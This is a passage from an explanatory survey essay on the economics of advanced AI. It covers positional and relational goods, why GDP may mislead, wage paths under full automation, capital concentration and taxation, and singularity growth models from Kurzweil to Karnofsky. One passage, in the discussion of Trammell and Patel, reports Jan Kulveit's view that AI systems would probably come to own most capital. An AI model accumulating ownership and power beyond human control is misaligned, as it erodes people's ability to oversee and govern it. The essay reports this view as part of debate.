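| Land | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| Total | $400,000 | $193,000 | $157,000 | $357,000 |

The building alone gets 81% cheaper, falling from $300,000 to $57,000. Altman's 2021 example was a robot-built house on land the buyer already owns, and that buyer would save most of the price. Buyers who also need land would save much less. If labour were free but nothing else changed, house and land together would still cost $170,000. If richer buyers bid the price of land up threefold, house and land together would be only 11% cheaper than today. If incomes had also tripled, they would cost about 70% less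 relative to what people earn.

In his 2025 essay *Three Observations*, Altman predicts that the prices of many goods will fall dramatically, while those of luxury goods and a few limited resources such as land may rise even more dramatically.

A scarce input matters less if producers can do without it. Builders can stack homes to save land, and Drexler's factories would replace rare metals with carbon, but neither technique creates more seafront. Nobody can manufacture more of the buyer's time either. A two-hour film takes two hours to watch however little it cost to make, so film-makers would still compete for viewers' time if AI made films free.

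### Goods that everyone cannot have at once

The economist Fred Hirsch called goods of this kind positional in his 1976 book *Social Limits to Growth*. Some are scarce by nature, some by social convention, and others get worse as more people use them. A quiet beach, a senior post and a place at the most prestigious university are all positional. Hirsch compared the competition for them to a crowd watching a parade. One person who stands on tiptoe sees better, but if everyone does, nobody sees better and everyone's legs ache. Higher productivity lets people bid more for positional goods without creating more of them.

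Semafor's *Elon Musk wants to give everyone "universal high income"* describes a future in which everyone can afford the good life "in a penthouse, of course". But penthouses would stay scarce, because a building has only one top floor. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, suggests that natural beaches, historical artefacts, restricted road lanes and cleared flight paths for private jets might also stay in fixed supply. Society would still need a way to allocate such goods, whether by price, queue, lottery or inheritance. Money could therefore still matter a great deal for a house by the sea even if it stopped mattering for food. The investor Vinod Khosla qualified Musk's forecast differently, saying that money would cease to matter "only if the politics permits this great abundance", which raises the separate question of who receives the gains.

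Part of the demand for scarce things seems to come from wanting what others cannot have. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas describes experiments with Kristof Madarasz in which people offered roughly twice as much for a product after learning that a random group of others could not have it. The subjects were anonymous, so they could not have been showing off.

Status may be less strictly limited than seafront, because there can be many kinds of it. In *At least you're likable*, Willemyns contrasts a society that has a single overall ranking with one in which every field has its own. Only one person can be the world's best-known musician, but a town with a choir, a chess club and a football team can have a different person at the top of each.

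### Goods that need a person

Human care and company stay scarce because there are only so many people, and for some services a machine would not be the same thing even if it did the job equally well. Imas calls this part of the economy the relational sector, which includes teaching, nursing, therapy, childcare, hospitality, live performance and handmade goods. In another of his experiments, with Graelin Mandel, people bid for art prints. Being the only copy added 44% to the value of human-made work but 21% to work made with AI, apparently because bidders felt that anything a machine had produced could be produced again.

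Imas expects spending to shift towards this sector as machines make other goods cheap, much as it shifted away from farming. About 40% of American workers farmed in 1900, and under 2% do now, although Americans eat at least as much. The Baumol effect explains part of such shifts, but he cites research by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, who attribute more than three quarters of them to rising incomes, because richer people want different things. Consistent with this, household surveys show that the richest fifth of American households spent 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall in 2022, and an even higher multiple on restaurant meals, entertainment and education.

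In a comment on Imas's essay, Trammell objects that this confuses being richer today with living in a richer future. The rich have spent more than the poor on human performers since the Dark Ages. People are now hundreds of times richer, yet they spend almost none of their income on human performers, presumably because inventors kept supplying other things to buy. What the rich buy today shows how people would spend more money on today's goods, but AI would add new goods.

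In the essay, Imas includes many workers besides performers and artists in the relational sector, and estimates that it currently employs nearly 50 million Americans. Most of them are teachers, nurses, carers and hospitality workers, whose jobs no machine could do until recently, so the figure does not show how many customers would pay extra for a person once a good machine was available. The experiments on art prints test that preference more directly, but only for art. Asterisk's *After Work, We'll Have Each Other* raises the further problem that people would get relational jobs through relationships, so those with few connections could be left out.

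Purpose might also become scarce. Keynes thought that people freed from economic pressure would face their "permanent problem" of how to live well, and he feared a general nervous breakdown among people trained to strive. Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) extends the worry to unpaid effort, which would lose its practical point if technology could do everything better. A pill could replace exercise, for example, and a machine could be a more patient parent than a human. Bostrom considers whether people could live for purposes they set themselves, as players do in a game, or for traditions and promises that only they can keep.

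### Why a better future could have slower growth

When some goods become nearly free and others stay scarce, GDP can be a poor guide to how well people live. Leaving investment aside, real GDP growth is the average growth in the quantity of each good, weighted by spending, so a good that becomes very cheap usually ends up counting for little. Trammell argues that this makes GDP unreliable for comparing possible futures, and that people should often hope for a future in which GDP grows more slowly.

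One of his examples begins with an economy that produces only food, and whose output grows by 5% a year. After a century, GDP is about 130 times its starting level. In a second version, somebody invents the string quartet at the start, and the number of performances grows by 1% a year. Food output still grows by 5%, so people have everything they would have had anyway, and music too. But the Baumol effect moves spending towards music, and GDP growth gradually falls towards 1%. If music took an average of 60% of spending over the century, GDP would grow by an average of 2.6% a year and end up only 13 times higher, a tenth of its level without music.

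If the quartets then disappeared, people would have the same amount of food as in the first history and nothing else, yet GDP would fall further. Measured GDP therefore depends on how an economy reached its current output as well as on the output itself.

The problem would disappear if everyone had the same tastes and divided their spending in the same proportions however rich they were. Most growth models assume such preferences, which economists call homothetic, but people spend a smaller share on food as they get richer. Better data would not help, because the definition itself causes the problem. Statisticians could put a value on free software or home cooking and still get a different answer for each route.

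Trammell also constructs a case in which every product has its own singularity but GDP does not. Each product eventually becomes free, as digital copies of *The Canterbury Tales* already are, but by then people are spending their money on newer ones. For a product that will be free after a time i, he derives

share of spending × growth rate = (−4i log i) × (−1/(i log i)) = 4

The share is a density because the model has a continuous range of products. People buy only products for which i is between zero and one, so total growth is always 4 per unit of time. One unit is the time between a product's first sale and its becoming free. If that took 200 years, measured growth would be 2% a year forever, even as more goods became free.

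Shortening that time to 20 years would raise growth to 20% a year, so AI that simply sped everything up would show up in GDP. But GDP can fail to capture progress that brings more kinds of goods. If researchers have to spread their effort over a longer list of products, each product may improve more slowly, and growth could fall while people became better off. Trammell still considers explosive GDP growth a natural result of full automation. He thinks there is about a one-in-three chance that some good in fixed supply, such as natural beaches or the human touch, will permanently hold GDP growth below ten times its present rate. In that case, a ban on renting out beaches could make GDP growth explode again, though it would leave people worse off.

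Lichtenberg (2026), in *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance*, reports Altman's prediction that GDP might plummet in a "forever deflationary world". Falling prices alone would reduce only GDP in current dollars, because statisticians remove price changes from real GDP. Trammell's objection, however, applies to real GDP.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, defends real GDP per person as a good starting point for measuring well-being, because most of what people need has a price. Trammell does not dispute that people in richer countries usually live better, or that later decades have usually been better than earlier ones, but neither pattern shows that the future with the fastest GDP growth is the best available.

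### Using the value of life instead

Nathan Rothschild, the richest man of the 1830s, died at 58 of an infection that $10 of antibiotics could probably cure today. Trammell and Jones (2026) start from this case (quoted in Faster, Please!'s *Measuring human welfare in the Age of AI*) in *When GDP Misleads* because more of the goods that existed in 1836 would not have helped him. They propose measuring progress by how much people will give up to stay alive.

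Economists can use wages to estimate how much people value reducing their risk of death. If workers want an extra $1,000 a year to take a job that kills one more worker in every 10,000 each year, they value a "statistical life" at $10 million. In theory, this value equals how good people expect the rest of their lives to be, divided by how much an extra dollar would add to their well-being. It can therefore rise because life gets better or because an extra dollar matters less.

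Interest rates help to separate the two. People who are free to save and borrow adjust their spending until a dollar is worth as much to them now as it will be later with interest. The value of an extra dollar must then change at the rate ρ − i, where ρ is how strongly people prefer the present and i is the interest rate. This gives

growth of lifetime well-being = growth of the value of life + ρ − i

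For the United States from 1940 to 2024, Trammell and Jones use 6.0% for the value of life, 1% for ρ and 4.7% for the interest rate. This implies that well-being grew by 2.3% a year, about sevenfold in total. A second estimate of the value of life gives a fivefold gain. The conventional method, which assumes that each extra dollar of consumption adds less to well-being than the last, gives only about a doubling. The formula also avoids the problem with real GDP, since it uses current dollars and needs no price index.

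An error of one percentage point in any input shifts the estimated growth in well-being by one point a year. If the right interest rate were four points above the rate on US Treasury bills, well-being would have fallen by more than half since 1940. Almost all of the estimated sevenfold rise comes from the 1940s and 1960s, when the estimated value of life rose by more than 10% a year. The same calculation shows well-being falling by 0.5% a year since 1980, or about a fifth in all, which is hard to reconcile with longer lives and many new products. The value of life could also rise because people fear death more, for example if fewer believe in heaven.

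Trammell doubts that any single number will serve every purpose. He suggests using an improved version of the value-of-life measure to track how well off people are, and energy use to track how fast civilisation is using up its available resources.

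## Wages and ownership when machines can do all work

Cheap goods only help people who have an income, and most people get theirs from work. What full automation would do to pay depends on two numbers:

average wage = output per worker × labour share

Suppose output per worker rises tenfold and labour's share of income starts at 60%.

| Labour share afterwards | Average wage, compared with before |
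|---|---|
| 60% | 10 times |
| 30% | 5 times |
| 6% | Unchanged |
| 3% | Half |

Pay can rise even as labour's share of income falls. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) gives official figures showing that the American labour share fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019. Output per worker needed to grow by less than 0.5% a year to offset this fall, and it grew much faster. The paper estimates that somewhat more automation would still raise average wages, though not everyone's. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* finds that automation always raises output per worker, but lowers wages if AI is a perfect substitute for labour.

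### Why wages can rise and then collapse

Korinek and Suh model the whole path to full automation. They rank tasks by complexity, meaning the computing power a machine needs to do them. People can do any task, while machines can do only those below a level of complexity that rises over time.

The table follows one of their examples, which has ten machines for every worker and an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.2. A machine is exactly as productive as a person at any task it can do. Output per worker and the wage both start at 1.

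| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 | 100% |
| 82% | 8.2 | 6.8 | 84% |
| 87% | 10.4 | 4.4 | 43% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.6 | 14% |
| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

At first, workers receive almost all the gains because machines are plentiful and people are scarce. Each task that machines take over frees people for the tasks that limit output. Later, the same ten machines are spread across more and more tasks, while people crowd into the few that remain. Wages fall by 85% between the peak and the last row, even though output rises by a third.

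People stop being scarce when the share of tasks that machines can do equals machines' share of the combined workforce, which here is 10/11, or 91%. Beyond that point, some people have to do work that machines could do, so a worker earns no more than a machine. Wages therefore reach their minimum while 9% of tasks still need a person. This threshold does not depend on the elasticity of substitution.

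The more machines there are per worker, the more tasks they must be able to do before people stop being scarce. With 100 machines per worker, people would stay scarce until machines could do 99% of tasks. Korinek and Suh describe the result as a race between automation and capital accumulation. In their main simulations, the elasticity is 0.5 and the stock of machines can grow by 18% a year in the long run. If some tasks always remain for people, long-run wage growth depends on how quickly machines take over the others.

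| Remaining human tasks taken over each year | Long-run wage growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 9% | 18% |
| 12% | 12% |
| 15% | 6% |
| More than 18% | None, after a collapse |

In the 12% and 15% rows output grows by 18% a year, so labour's share shrinks towards zero even though wages keep rising.

Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios. In the business-as-usual scenario, automation continues at the 1% pace and wages roughly keep up with output. If machines can do everything within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before automation is complete. If full automation takes five years, wages collapse after about three. In the fourth scenario, AI takes over many tasks quickly but a long tail remains. Wages collapse, then start to recover around the ninth year, once there are enough machines to make workers scarce again.

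The starting values in these simulations imply that full automation leaves wages about 64% below their initial level. Output then grows by 18% a year while wages stay flat, but wages stay flat only because the simulations assume that technology does not otherwise improve. If automated research made machines and people more productive, wages would rise from this lower level. At 2% a year, they would take about 50 years to recover.

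Scarce land or minerals make the outlook for wages worse. When Korinek and Suh assume that a fixed resource earns 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual, and labor stops being scarce after 25. The limited resource slows the accumulation of machines, so automation outpaces it. Reserving enough jobs for people, such as those of judges and priests, could keep wages growing.

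### Restrepo's ceiling on pay

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) assumes that AI can eventually do all work given enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. Replacing a person still means giving up whatever else the same computers could produce. If replacing a translator takes computing power that could otherwise produce $50,000 of output a year, an employer will pay the translator at most $50,000 a year.

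This ceiling does not rise as the economy grows. Once computers can do all the work that growth requires, each extra unit of computing power adds a fixed amount of output. If computing power grows a thousandfold, output eventually does too, but the translator still earns $50,000. Labour's share of income is then at most

human computing power / (human + machine computing power)

where human computing power means the amount needed to replace everyone's work. Restrepo puts a brain at 10^15 to 10^18 operations per second and all today's computers at 10^21. Eight billion brains would then equal between 8,000 and 8 million times the world's computers, so the formula does not yet limit labour's share much. He cites a long-run estimate for computers of 10^54, which would reduce the share to practically nothing.

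People would earn most in the work that is hardest for computers, which is not always the work that people find hard. Some might keep jobs that growth does not depend on, which Restrepo calls supplementary work. His examples include hospitality, crafts and live performance. Pay for this work is also below the ceiling, since employers would otherwise use computers.

That last step assumes that enough computing power can make up for any missing human touch. In *Discussion*, a published response, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt this for sport, where human struggle is part of what people pay to see. If fans accepted no machine as a substitute, nothing would cap the pay of the most popular athletes, and it could rise with their fans' incomes.

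### Whether the two models disagree

Restrepo concludes that workers as a group earn at least as much after AGI as before. In his proof, he imagines some of them moving to a zone without AI and producing as they used to. They could still earn their old wages there, so market wages must be at least as high for them to stay.

This result seems to contradict Korinek and Suh's mainly because the two start from different points. Restrepo compares full automation with an economy that has no computing power. In the ten-machine example above, wages also end no lower than they were with no automation. Korinek and Suh's simulations begin with machines already doing 61% of tasks, and today's workers benefit from being scarce in such an economy. If they moved to Restrepo's zone, they could not take that economy's machines with them. Thompson and colleagues similarly object that gains relative to no automation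 do not show that workers would gain relative to today.

The zone would also have to compete with the AI economy for land and energy. Restrepo accepts that the proof then fails for wages alone, but he shows that wages and land income together would still not fall.

The two models also agree that the transition is more dangerous for workers when machines' abilities run far ahead of the number of machines. Restrepo finds that if AI can already do the work but computing power is scarce, total wages rise smoothly, although some workers' pay falls for a time. If computing power is plentiful and each new ability arrives suddenly, pay can drop abruptly.

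### Why ownership would decide incomes

In both models, nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of machines. Ownership is far less equal than pay, because each person has only one brain but can own any amount of capital.

The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next, because the rich save more and earn higher returns. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), Trammell and Patel argue that he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future. Until now, accumulating capital has limited inequality by lowering returns and raising wages, because extra hammers are worth little without people to use them. If robots can use the hammers, accumulating capital will no longer have this effect.

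The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and probably well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. The richest 1% of households own 54% of those shares and the poorest half own 1%. If all income came from capital and people owned capital in today's proportions, the American income Gini would rise to about 0.75, above the highest on record for any country, 0.63. It could go higher, because much of what poorer families own is housing, which would gain little from automation.

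Differences in saving would then widen the gap. Take two families with equal wealth, one of which reinvests 90% of its returns and the other 50%. At a return of 5%, the first family would be 2.6 times as rich as the second after 50 years. At 20%, it would be 33 times as rich. Private companies could widen the gap further, because small investors can rarely buy into them. Private companies' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

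Today the young can save from their wages. Without significant wages, what they own would depend on what their parents passed on, and a family that spent its fortune could hardly ever earn it back. Poor countries would face a similar problem. They have been catching up by importing equipment that makes their workers more productive, but this would no longer give them an advantage if production did not need workers.

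### Replies to Trammell and Patel

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objects that a rising capital share need not reach 100%. For capital to outgrow labour without limit, its return must always exceed depreciation plus the 3% to 5% that savers want in return for delaying consumption. AI hardware goes out of date so quickly that depreciation could be 30% a year. If returns fell below about 33%, accumulation would stop, perhaps when capital was earning 70% or 80% of income.

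The machines in Korinek and Suh's model would pass this test, since they yield half their value each year, but higher depreciation would cut the economy's growth from 18% to 8%. Machines that yielded a third of their value each year would be borderline. However, most of the 30% depreciation is obsolescence, which weakens the argument. An old chip loses value when a new one does the same work for less, and the same savings then buy more computing power. Scarce land would be a stronger reason for accumulation to stop.

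Albrecht also argues that taxing capital would hurt workers. If savers require a certain return after tax, they respond to a tax by building fewer machines, which lowers wages. This is a serious problem while wages depend on the number of machines. In Korinek and Suh's basic model, wages no longer depend on it after full automation, so the tax would slow growth without reducing wages. Even before full automation, workers could be better off if they received enough of the revenue.

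In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises but rejects the premises. They assume that people will still own the capital and that governments will enforce people's claims to it, even when AI makes better decisions than any person. In a comment on the essay, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit argues that AI systems would probably end up owning most capital, because they would know far more about which new kinds of capital were worth having. He also expects states to depend less on their citizens once machines do the work of officials and soldiers. Growth models take ownership as given, so they cannot settle who would end up owning the capital.

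Writers also disagree about whether inequality would matter. Zvi would happily accept being a thousand times richer while others owned galaxies, as long as they could not turn their wealth into power over everyone else. Preventing poverty would be cheap. If output per person rose a hundredfold, sharing 1% of it equally would give everyone today's average output. Limiting the gap between rich and poor would take much more redistribution.

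### What the models imply for sharing the gains

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, show that as capital's share of output approaches 100%, the largest share of output a government can raise by taxing wages falls towards zero. They would first move to taxing consumption, which does not discourage saving if the rate stays constant. If AI systems later absorbed most resources, there would be too little human consumption to tax, and governments would have to tax the systems' capital. In a simple version of their model, the best rate equals people's rate of impatience, or about 4% of the capital each year. With this tax, capital that would otherwise grow by 18% a year would still grow by about 14%.

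Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, compare redistribution policies in a single model. They expect AI software to become so plentiful that computers and robots are the bottleneck, and nearly all income eventually goes to their owners. Only policies that spread ownership of that hardware, or the income from it, would then reduce inequality permanently, such as giving everyone a share of the capital or funding a basic income with capital taxes.

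The two papers differ partly because they have different aims. A consumption tax can pay for a generous basic income while slowing growth only a little, but Trammell and Patel point out that a flat consumption tax would not stop ownership from becoming ever more concentrated. They prefer progressive taxes on capital, especially on large inheritances, which they think would discourage saving less.

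A basic income would also have to rise with the economy. If it started at 20% of average income and stayed fixed while incomes grew by 18% a year, it would be worth only 1% of the average after 18 years. Income from publicly owned shares would keep pace automatically. In the earlier case, where output rises tenfold, labour's share falls to 3% and wages halve, suppose the state owned a fifth of all capital and divided the income equally among workers. Each would receive about 3.2 times the old average wage. If the state reinvested 56% of that income, the saving rate in Korinek and Suh's economy, each would still receive 1.4 times the old wage.

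Taxes on capital also depend on the capital staying in the country. Trammell and Patel calculate that when returns are 5% a year, investors who put all their new money into a low-tax country need about a decade to have twice as much there as in a high-tax one. If returns were 100%, they would need at most a year. Land cannot move, but natural resources earn too small a share of today's income for a tax on them to raise much. Countries that own little of the world's AI would have the least to share, because the profits would go abroad. Growiec and colleagues note that it would make no difference to those countries' citizens whether foreigners or autonomous AI systems collected the money.

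## Accelerating progress in transhumanist and longtermist writing

Transhumanists hold that people can and should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind, including ageing. Longtermists hold that improving the distant future is one of the most important moral priorities of the present. Writers in both groups expect progress to accelerate, and most of their arguments contain a growth equation familiar to economists, though often with different numbers. Longtermists also make claims about what is at stake.

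### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001) argues in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that every evolutionary process speeds up because each stage provides better tools for the next. He treats biology and technology as one such process. The first cells took billions of years to evolve, humans took a few million, and the World Wide Web spread in under a decade. Each technology follows an S-curve, improving slowly, then quickly, then hardly at all as it nears its limits. Another technology then replaces it, so overall progress continues.

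His best evidence concerns computing. He plotted the computing speed that $1,000 would buy for 49 calculators and computers built over the twentieth century. Speed per dollar grew at an increasing rate, doubling every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. The trend continued through five successive technologies, from electromechanical parts to integrated circuits, so it did not depend on any one kind of hardware.

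The evidence that technology in general is accelerating is much weaker. Kurzweil claims that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade, based on the dates of "paradigm shifts" such as the first cells and the wheel. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, warns that recent events seem more dramatic and leave more records, so turning points appear to cluster near the present. Researchers can also easily pick events that fit. The physicist Theodore Modis fitted an S-curve to one collection of turning points, which put the present about halfway through the history of the universe. Kurzweil replotted the same data and found rapid acceleration.

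Assuming that the rate of progress doubles every ten years, Kurzweil calculates that a century of progress at the year-2000 rate would take 25 years, and that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years' worth. These figures match a calculation that applies the rate reached at the end of each decade to the whole decade. If the rate doubled smoothly, they would be 30 years and about 14,800 years' worth. The unit is a bigger problem than the arithmetic, since nobody has a good way to measure a "year of progress" across all technology.

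### What his equations assume

Kurzweil's model has two quantities. V is the computing power that a dollar buys, and W is knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that

V = c₁ × W

rate of change of W = c₂ × V

where c₁ and c₂ are constants. Each quantity feeds the other, and both grow exponentially. To make growth accelerate, he adds spending on computing, N, which grows exponentially for reasons outside the model:

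growth rate of W = c₁ × c₂ × N

The growth rate now rises by a constant percentage each year, which is double exponential growth. (The solution that Kurzweil prints is slightly different. In it the growth rate rises by a constant amount each year, but solving his equation gives the double exponential he wanted.)

He also fits a formula to the 49 machines:

calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

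Here the growth rate of computing power rises by 1.2% a year, so that rate takes 57 years to double. That is nearly six times the decade he gives for technology in general, even though computing is his strongest example.

The equation for W is an idea production function with λ equal to one, β equal to zero and spending on computing in place of researchers. A β of zero means that ideas never get harder to find, which the history of chips contradicts. Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* cites an estimate that the research effort needed to keep the number of transistors on a chip doubling about every two years (Moore's law) rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. If λ were one and β were zero, that increase would have made chips improve 18 times as fast instead of at a steady rate.

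Kurzweil's model also leaves out where the money for N comes from. Sandberg points out that if better computers made the economy richer and some of the extra income paid for more computing, the model would reach infinity at a finite date. Kurzweil's version stays finite only because he fixes the growth of spending in advance. In a discussion with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec, he said he found faster growth hard to justify in theory and infinite information implausible.

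Some economists have reasoned the same way. Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen ruled out any equation in which knowledge becomes infinite in finite time, which left them with exponential growth. Sandberg thinks this requirement is too strict, because a model can describe growth well for a long time before it breaks down.

The loop between knowledge and computing has a counterpart in growth economics, though with an optimistic value of β. The 49-machine formula and the dates of paradigm shifts are curves fitted to past data, and they give forecasters no way to predict when the pattern will end.

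### Vinge's idea in Moravec's equations

Vinge's 1993 essay compares the singularity to the step from animals to humans and uses no equations. Animals adapt mostly through natural selection, while people can imagine the results of an action and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge thought that machines able to run such simulations even faster would open a similar gap.

Moravec tried to put this into mathematics, in models that Sandberg sets out. Each unit of knowledge multiplies computer speed V by a constant factor. If people do all the research at a steady pace, computers improve exponentially, as under Moore's law. If computers do all of it, V follows the hyperbolic equation with p equal to two. Adding the two kinds of research together gives

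growth rate of V = c × (1 + V)

where 1 stands for people's research and V for the machines'. The table assumes that speed would double every 18 months if people worked alone.

| Machines' research compared with people's | Growth rate compared with people alone | Time until V is infinite |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 times | 10 years |
| 10% | 1.1 times | 5.2 years |
| Equal | 2 times | 18 months |
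| 10 times | 11 times | 2.5 months |
| 100 times | 101 times | 8 days |

In the first row, infinity is ten years away but growth is only 1% faster than before, so the usual statistics would show nothing.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom reached the same curve in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to Thorstad, machine intelligence in Bostrom's model doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 and becomes infinite at 18. Moravec's equation gives the same numbers from the third row onwards. Both models, like Kurzweil's, set β to zero. A β between zero and one would delay the singularity, and if β were above one, growth would eventually slow down.

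Solomonoff's 1985 model, also in Sandberg's survey, is closer to economics because it includes a budget. A research community spends a fixed sum each year on machine researchers, and computing gets cheaper faster as the community grows. Computing power per dollar initially doubles every four years. If the first year's budget buys as much research capacity as all the human researchers together, research capacity becomes infinite after about four and a half years. With a tenth of that budget it takes 11 years, and with a hundredth, about 21. Cutting spending a hundredfold therefore delays the singularity by less than two decades, but only because this model also assumes that ideas never get harder to find.

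### Kurzweil's economic forecast

Kurzweil expected the growth of the whole economy to accelerate along with computing. His 2001 essay points to American labour productivity, which grew by 1.6% a year until 1994, by 2.4% a year after that, and by 5.3% in one quarter of 2000. He concluded that the underlying growth rate would double about every decade. On that view, investors were badly undervaluing the future, and share prices should triple, adding $40 trillion to the world's wealth.

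This was a lot to infer from six years of a boom. According to the essay, policymakers then considered 3.5% growth safe. Doubling that rate every decade gives 7% in 2010, 14% in 2020 and about 21% in 2026, but American growth has stayed close to its old trend. Econlib (2005), in a post on Kurzweil's ideas, suggested the milder test of whether output per person would more than quintuple by 2025. That required growth of 8.4% a year. At the usual 2%, output per person rises by only about half in 20 years.

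Kurzweil also argued that official statistics miss improvements in quality and so understate growth by at least one percentage point a year. Even if he was right, a constant error of that size would make growth look lower in every decade without hiding an acceleration.

Mediafax's *„Profetul” singularității* reports that Ray Kurzweil's 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, keeps his forecasts of human-level machine intelligence in 2029 and a singularity in 2045, by which time he expects people to have merged with AI. His failed growth forecast shows that computers can become vastly cheaper for 25 years without the economy speeding up, but it does not show that his dates for AI are wrong.

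### Quiggin's objection about demand

In *The singularity and the knife-edge*, the Australian economist John Quiggin, writing as John Q (2005), accepted that computers might become a thousand times cheaper over 20 years and considered two possible outcomes. Computers might do mostly the same things as before at almost no cost, in which case their contribution to growth would shrink to nothing. Or digital technology might take over more and more of the economy, and each part it took over would start to improve as fast as computing. This had already happened in communications, where productivity grew by 4% or 5% a year for decades, then by about 70% a year from around 1990, as broadband replaced modems.

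The outcome depends on the elasticity of demand for computing, meaning the percentage by which people buy more of it when its price falls by 1%. As computing gets cheaper, people spend a growing share of their income on it if the elasticity is above one, and a shrinking share if it is below one. The share matters because, as the economist Arnold Kling notes, computers add to overall productivity growth by their own productivity growth times their share of the economy.

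In the example below, computing starts at 3% of spending and its price halves every two years, so its productivity grows by about 41% a year. The elasticity is between computing and everything else.

| Elasticity | Computing's share after 20 years | Its contribution to annual growth by then |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 0.04 points |
| 1 | 3% | 1.2 points |
| 1.1 | 5.8% | 2.4 points |
| 1.5 | 50% | 21 points |

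Steady growth requires an elasticity very close to one, a condition Quiggin calls a knife-edge. He suggests that something might keep the elasticity there. In weather forecasting, for example, each equal improvement in accuracy requires multiplying the computing power used. If most problems eventually become like this, even exponentially cheaper computing will yield only steady gains.

In 2005 Quiggin guessed that the elasticity was slightly above one. Jones and Tonetti later found that the share of income going to owners of computers rose in the 1990s and then fell below its starting point, which suggests an elasticity slightly below one over the whole period. Quiggin republished the argument in October 2026, in *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin 2026), after reading a discussion of Moll and Imas's work on AI and growth. He added that superhuman AI, like fusion power, is always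 20 years away.

The objection is strong against Kurzweil, who infers faster growth directly from cheaper computing. It is less decisive against the later models of automation, in which the elasticity can change. A cheap robot that can rewire a house, for example, is a much better substitute for an electrician than a cheaper spreadsheet is. Quiggin's second case already allows for this, and he declined to rule that case out in *Singularity review repost* (2012). He wrote that a few years of growth at 70% would make most economic calculations irrelevant, so even a small chance of it was worth planning for.

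### Bostrom and Davidson on the record of growth

Longtermists rely less on trends in computing. In the opening chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom uses Hanson's growth modes to show that another large jump in growth would have precedents. He treats this as a reason to keep an open mind, and bases his main argument on how machines could improve themselves.

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, gives the most thorough treatment of growth economics in this literature. Open Philanthropy, where he worked, wanted to know how soon AI might transform the world. His colleague Ajeya Cotra had estimated a 50% chance that AI that would make the world economy grow by 20% to 30% a year would be developed by 2050, and an 80% chance that it would be developed by 2100. Davidson asked whether economics gave good reason to dismiss the possibility of such fast growth.

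Davidson found that the data support two different forecasts. The steady 2% growth of the past 150 years suggests that growth will continue at that rate. But over 10,000 years, growth in world output took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% and only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. Extending that pattern would give 30% growth within decades. Davidson gives the first forecast more weight for the near future, because its data are newer and better, and the second more weight over longer periods.

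He takes 30% growth seriously for three reasons. First, AI could restore a feedback loop that falling birth rates broke, in which more output supported more people, who produced more ideas. Second, standard growth models predict explosive growth once capital can replace labour, including models that economists built to explain steady growth. Third, growth has sped up greatly in the past, so 120 steady years are too few to rule out another acceleration, even for someone who trusts none of these models.

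Against this, Davidson reports a survey in which every expert thought it at least 90% likely that income per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average until 2100. Their average forecast was 2.1%. The survey is weaker evidence than it looks, because the experts rated their own expertise at six out of ten and the survey included growth figures for the twentieth century only. An average also hides late changes. An economy that grew by 2% a year for 75 years and then by 30% for five would average about 3.6%.

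Davidson concludes that explosive growth by 2100 is plausible but far from certain. He also finds stagnation highly plausible, since the number of researchers will grow more slowly as population growth falls. He draws much more on economics than Kurzweil does, and his claims are much more modest.

### Karnofsky's most important century

Holden Karnofsky's 2021 essay series, *The Most Important Century*, uses Davidson's conclusion in a larger argument. It argues that AI able to automate science and technology may well arrive this century and could quickly lead to a civilisation that spreads through the galaxy. Decisions made around that time might then shape everything that follows. Karnofsky draws on economics to argue that the change could be fast, and he considers the century important because the consequences could last so long.

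*This Can't Go On* argues that steady economic growth must be a brief phase in history, however normal it feels. If the world economy kept growing by 2% a year for another 8,200 years, it would become about 3 × 10^70 times as large, a factor greater than the number of atoms in the galaxy. The arithmetic is right, and it means that the steadiness of recent growth is not a good reason to dismiss an explosion this century. But it doesn't give a reason to expect one, because the current phase could last thousands more years and could end in a slowdown.

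In *A note on historical economic growth*, Karnofsky argues that his case would be somewhat weaker but would survive if the early growth data turned out to be wrong. This is because Hanson's model of separate growth modes also points to a dramatic speed-up within the next century or so, and the theoretical argument about automation does not depend on ancient history.

Karnofsky goes further than many economists in thinking that automating research alone would be enough for explosive growth, even if people still had to produce the goods. Trammell and Korinek find that, under a common estimate of how fast ideas get harder to find, this would raise long-run growth only slightly. Under that estimate, Karnofsky's claim would hold only if automated research quickly led to automated production.

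### A century of progress in a decade

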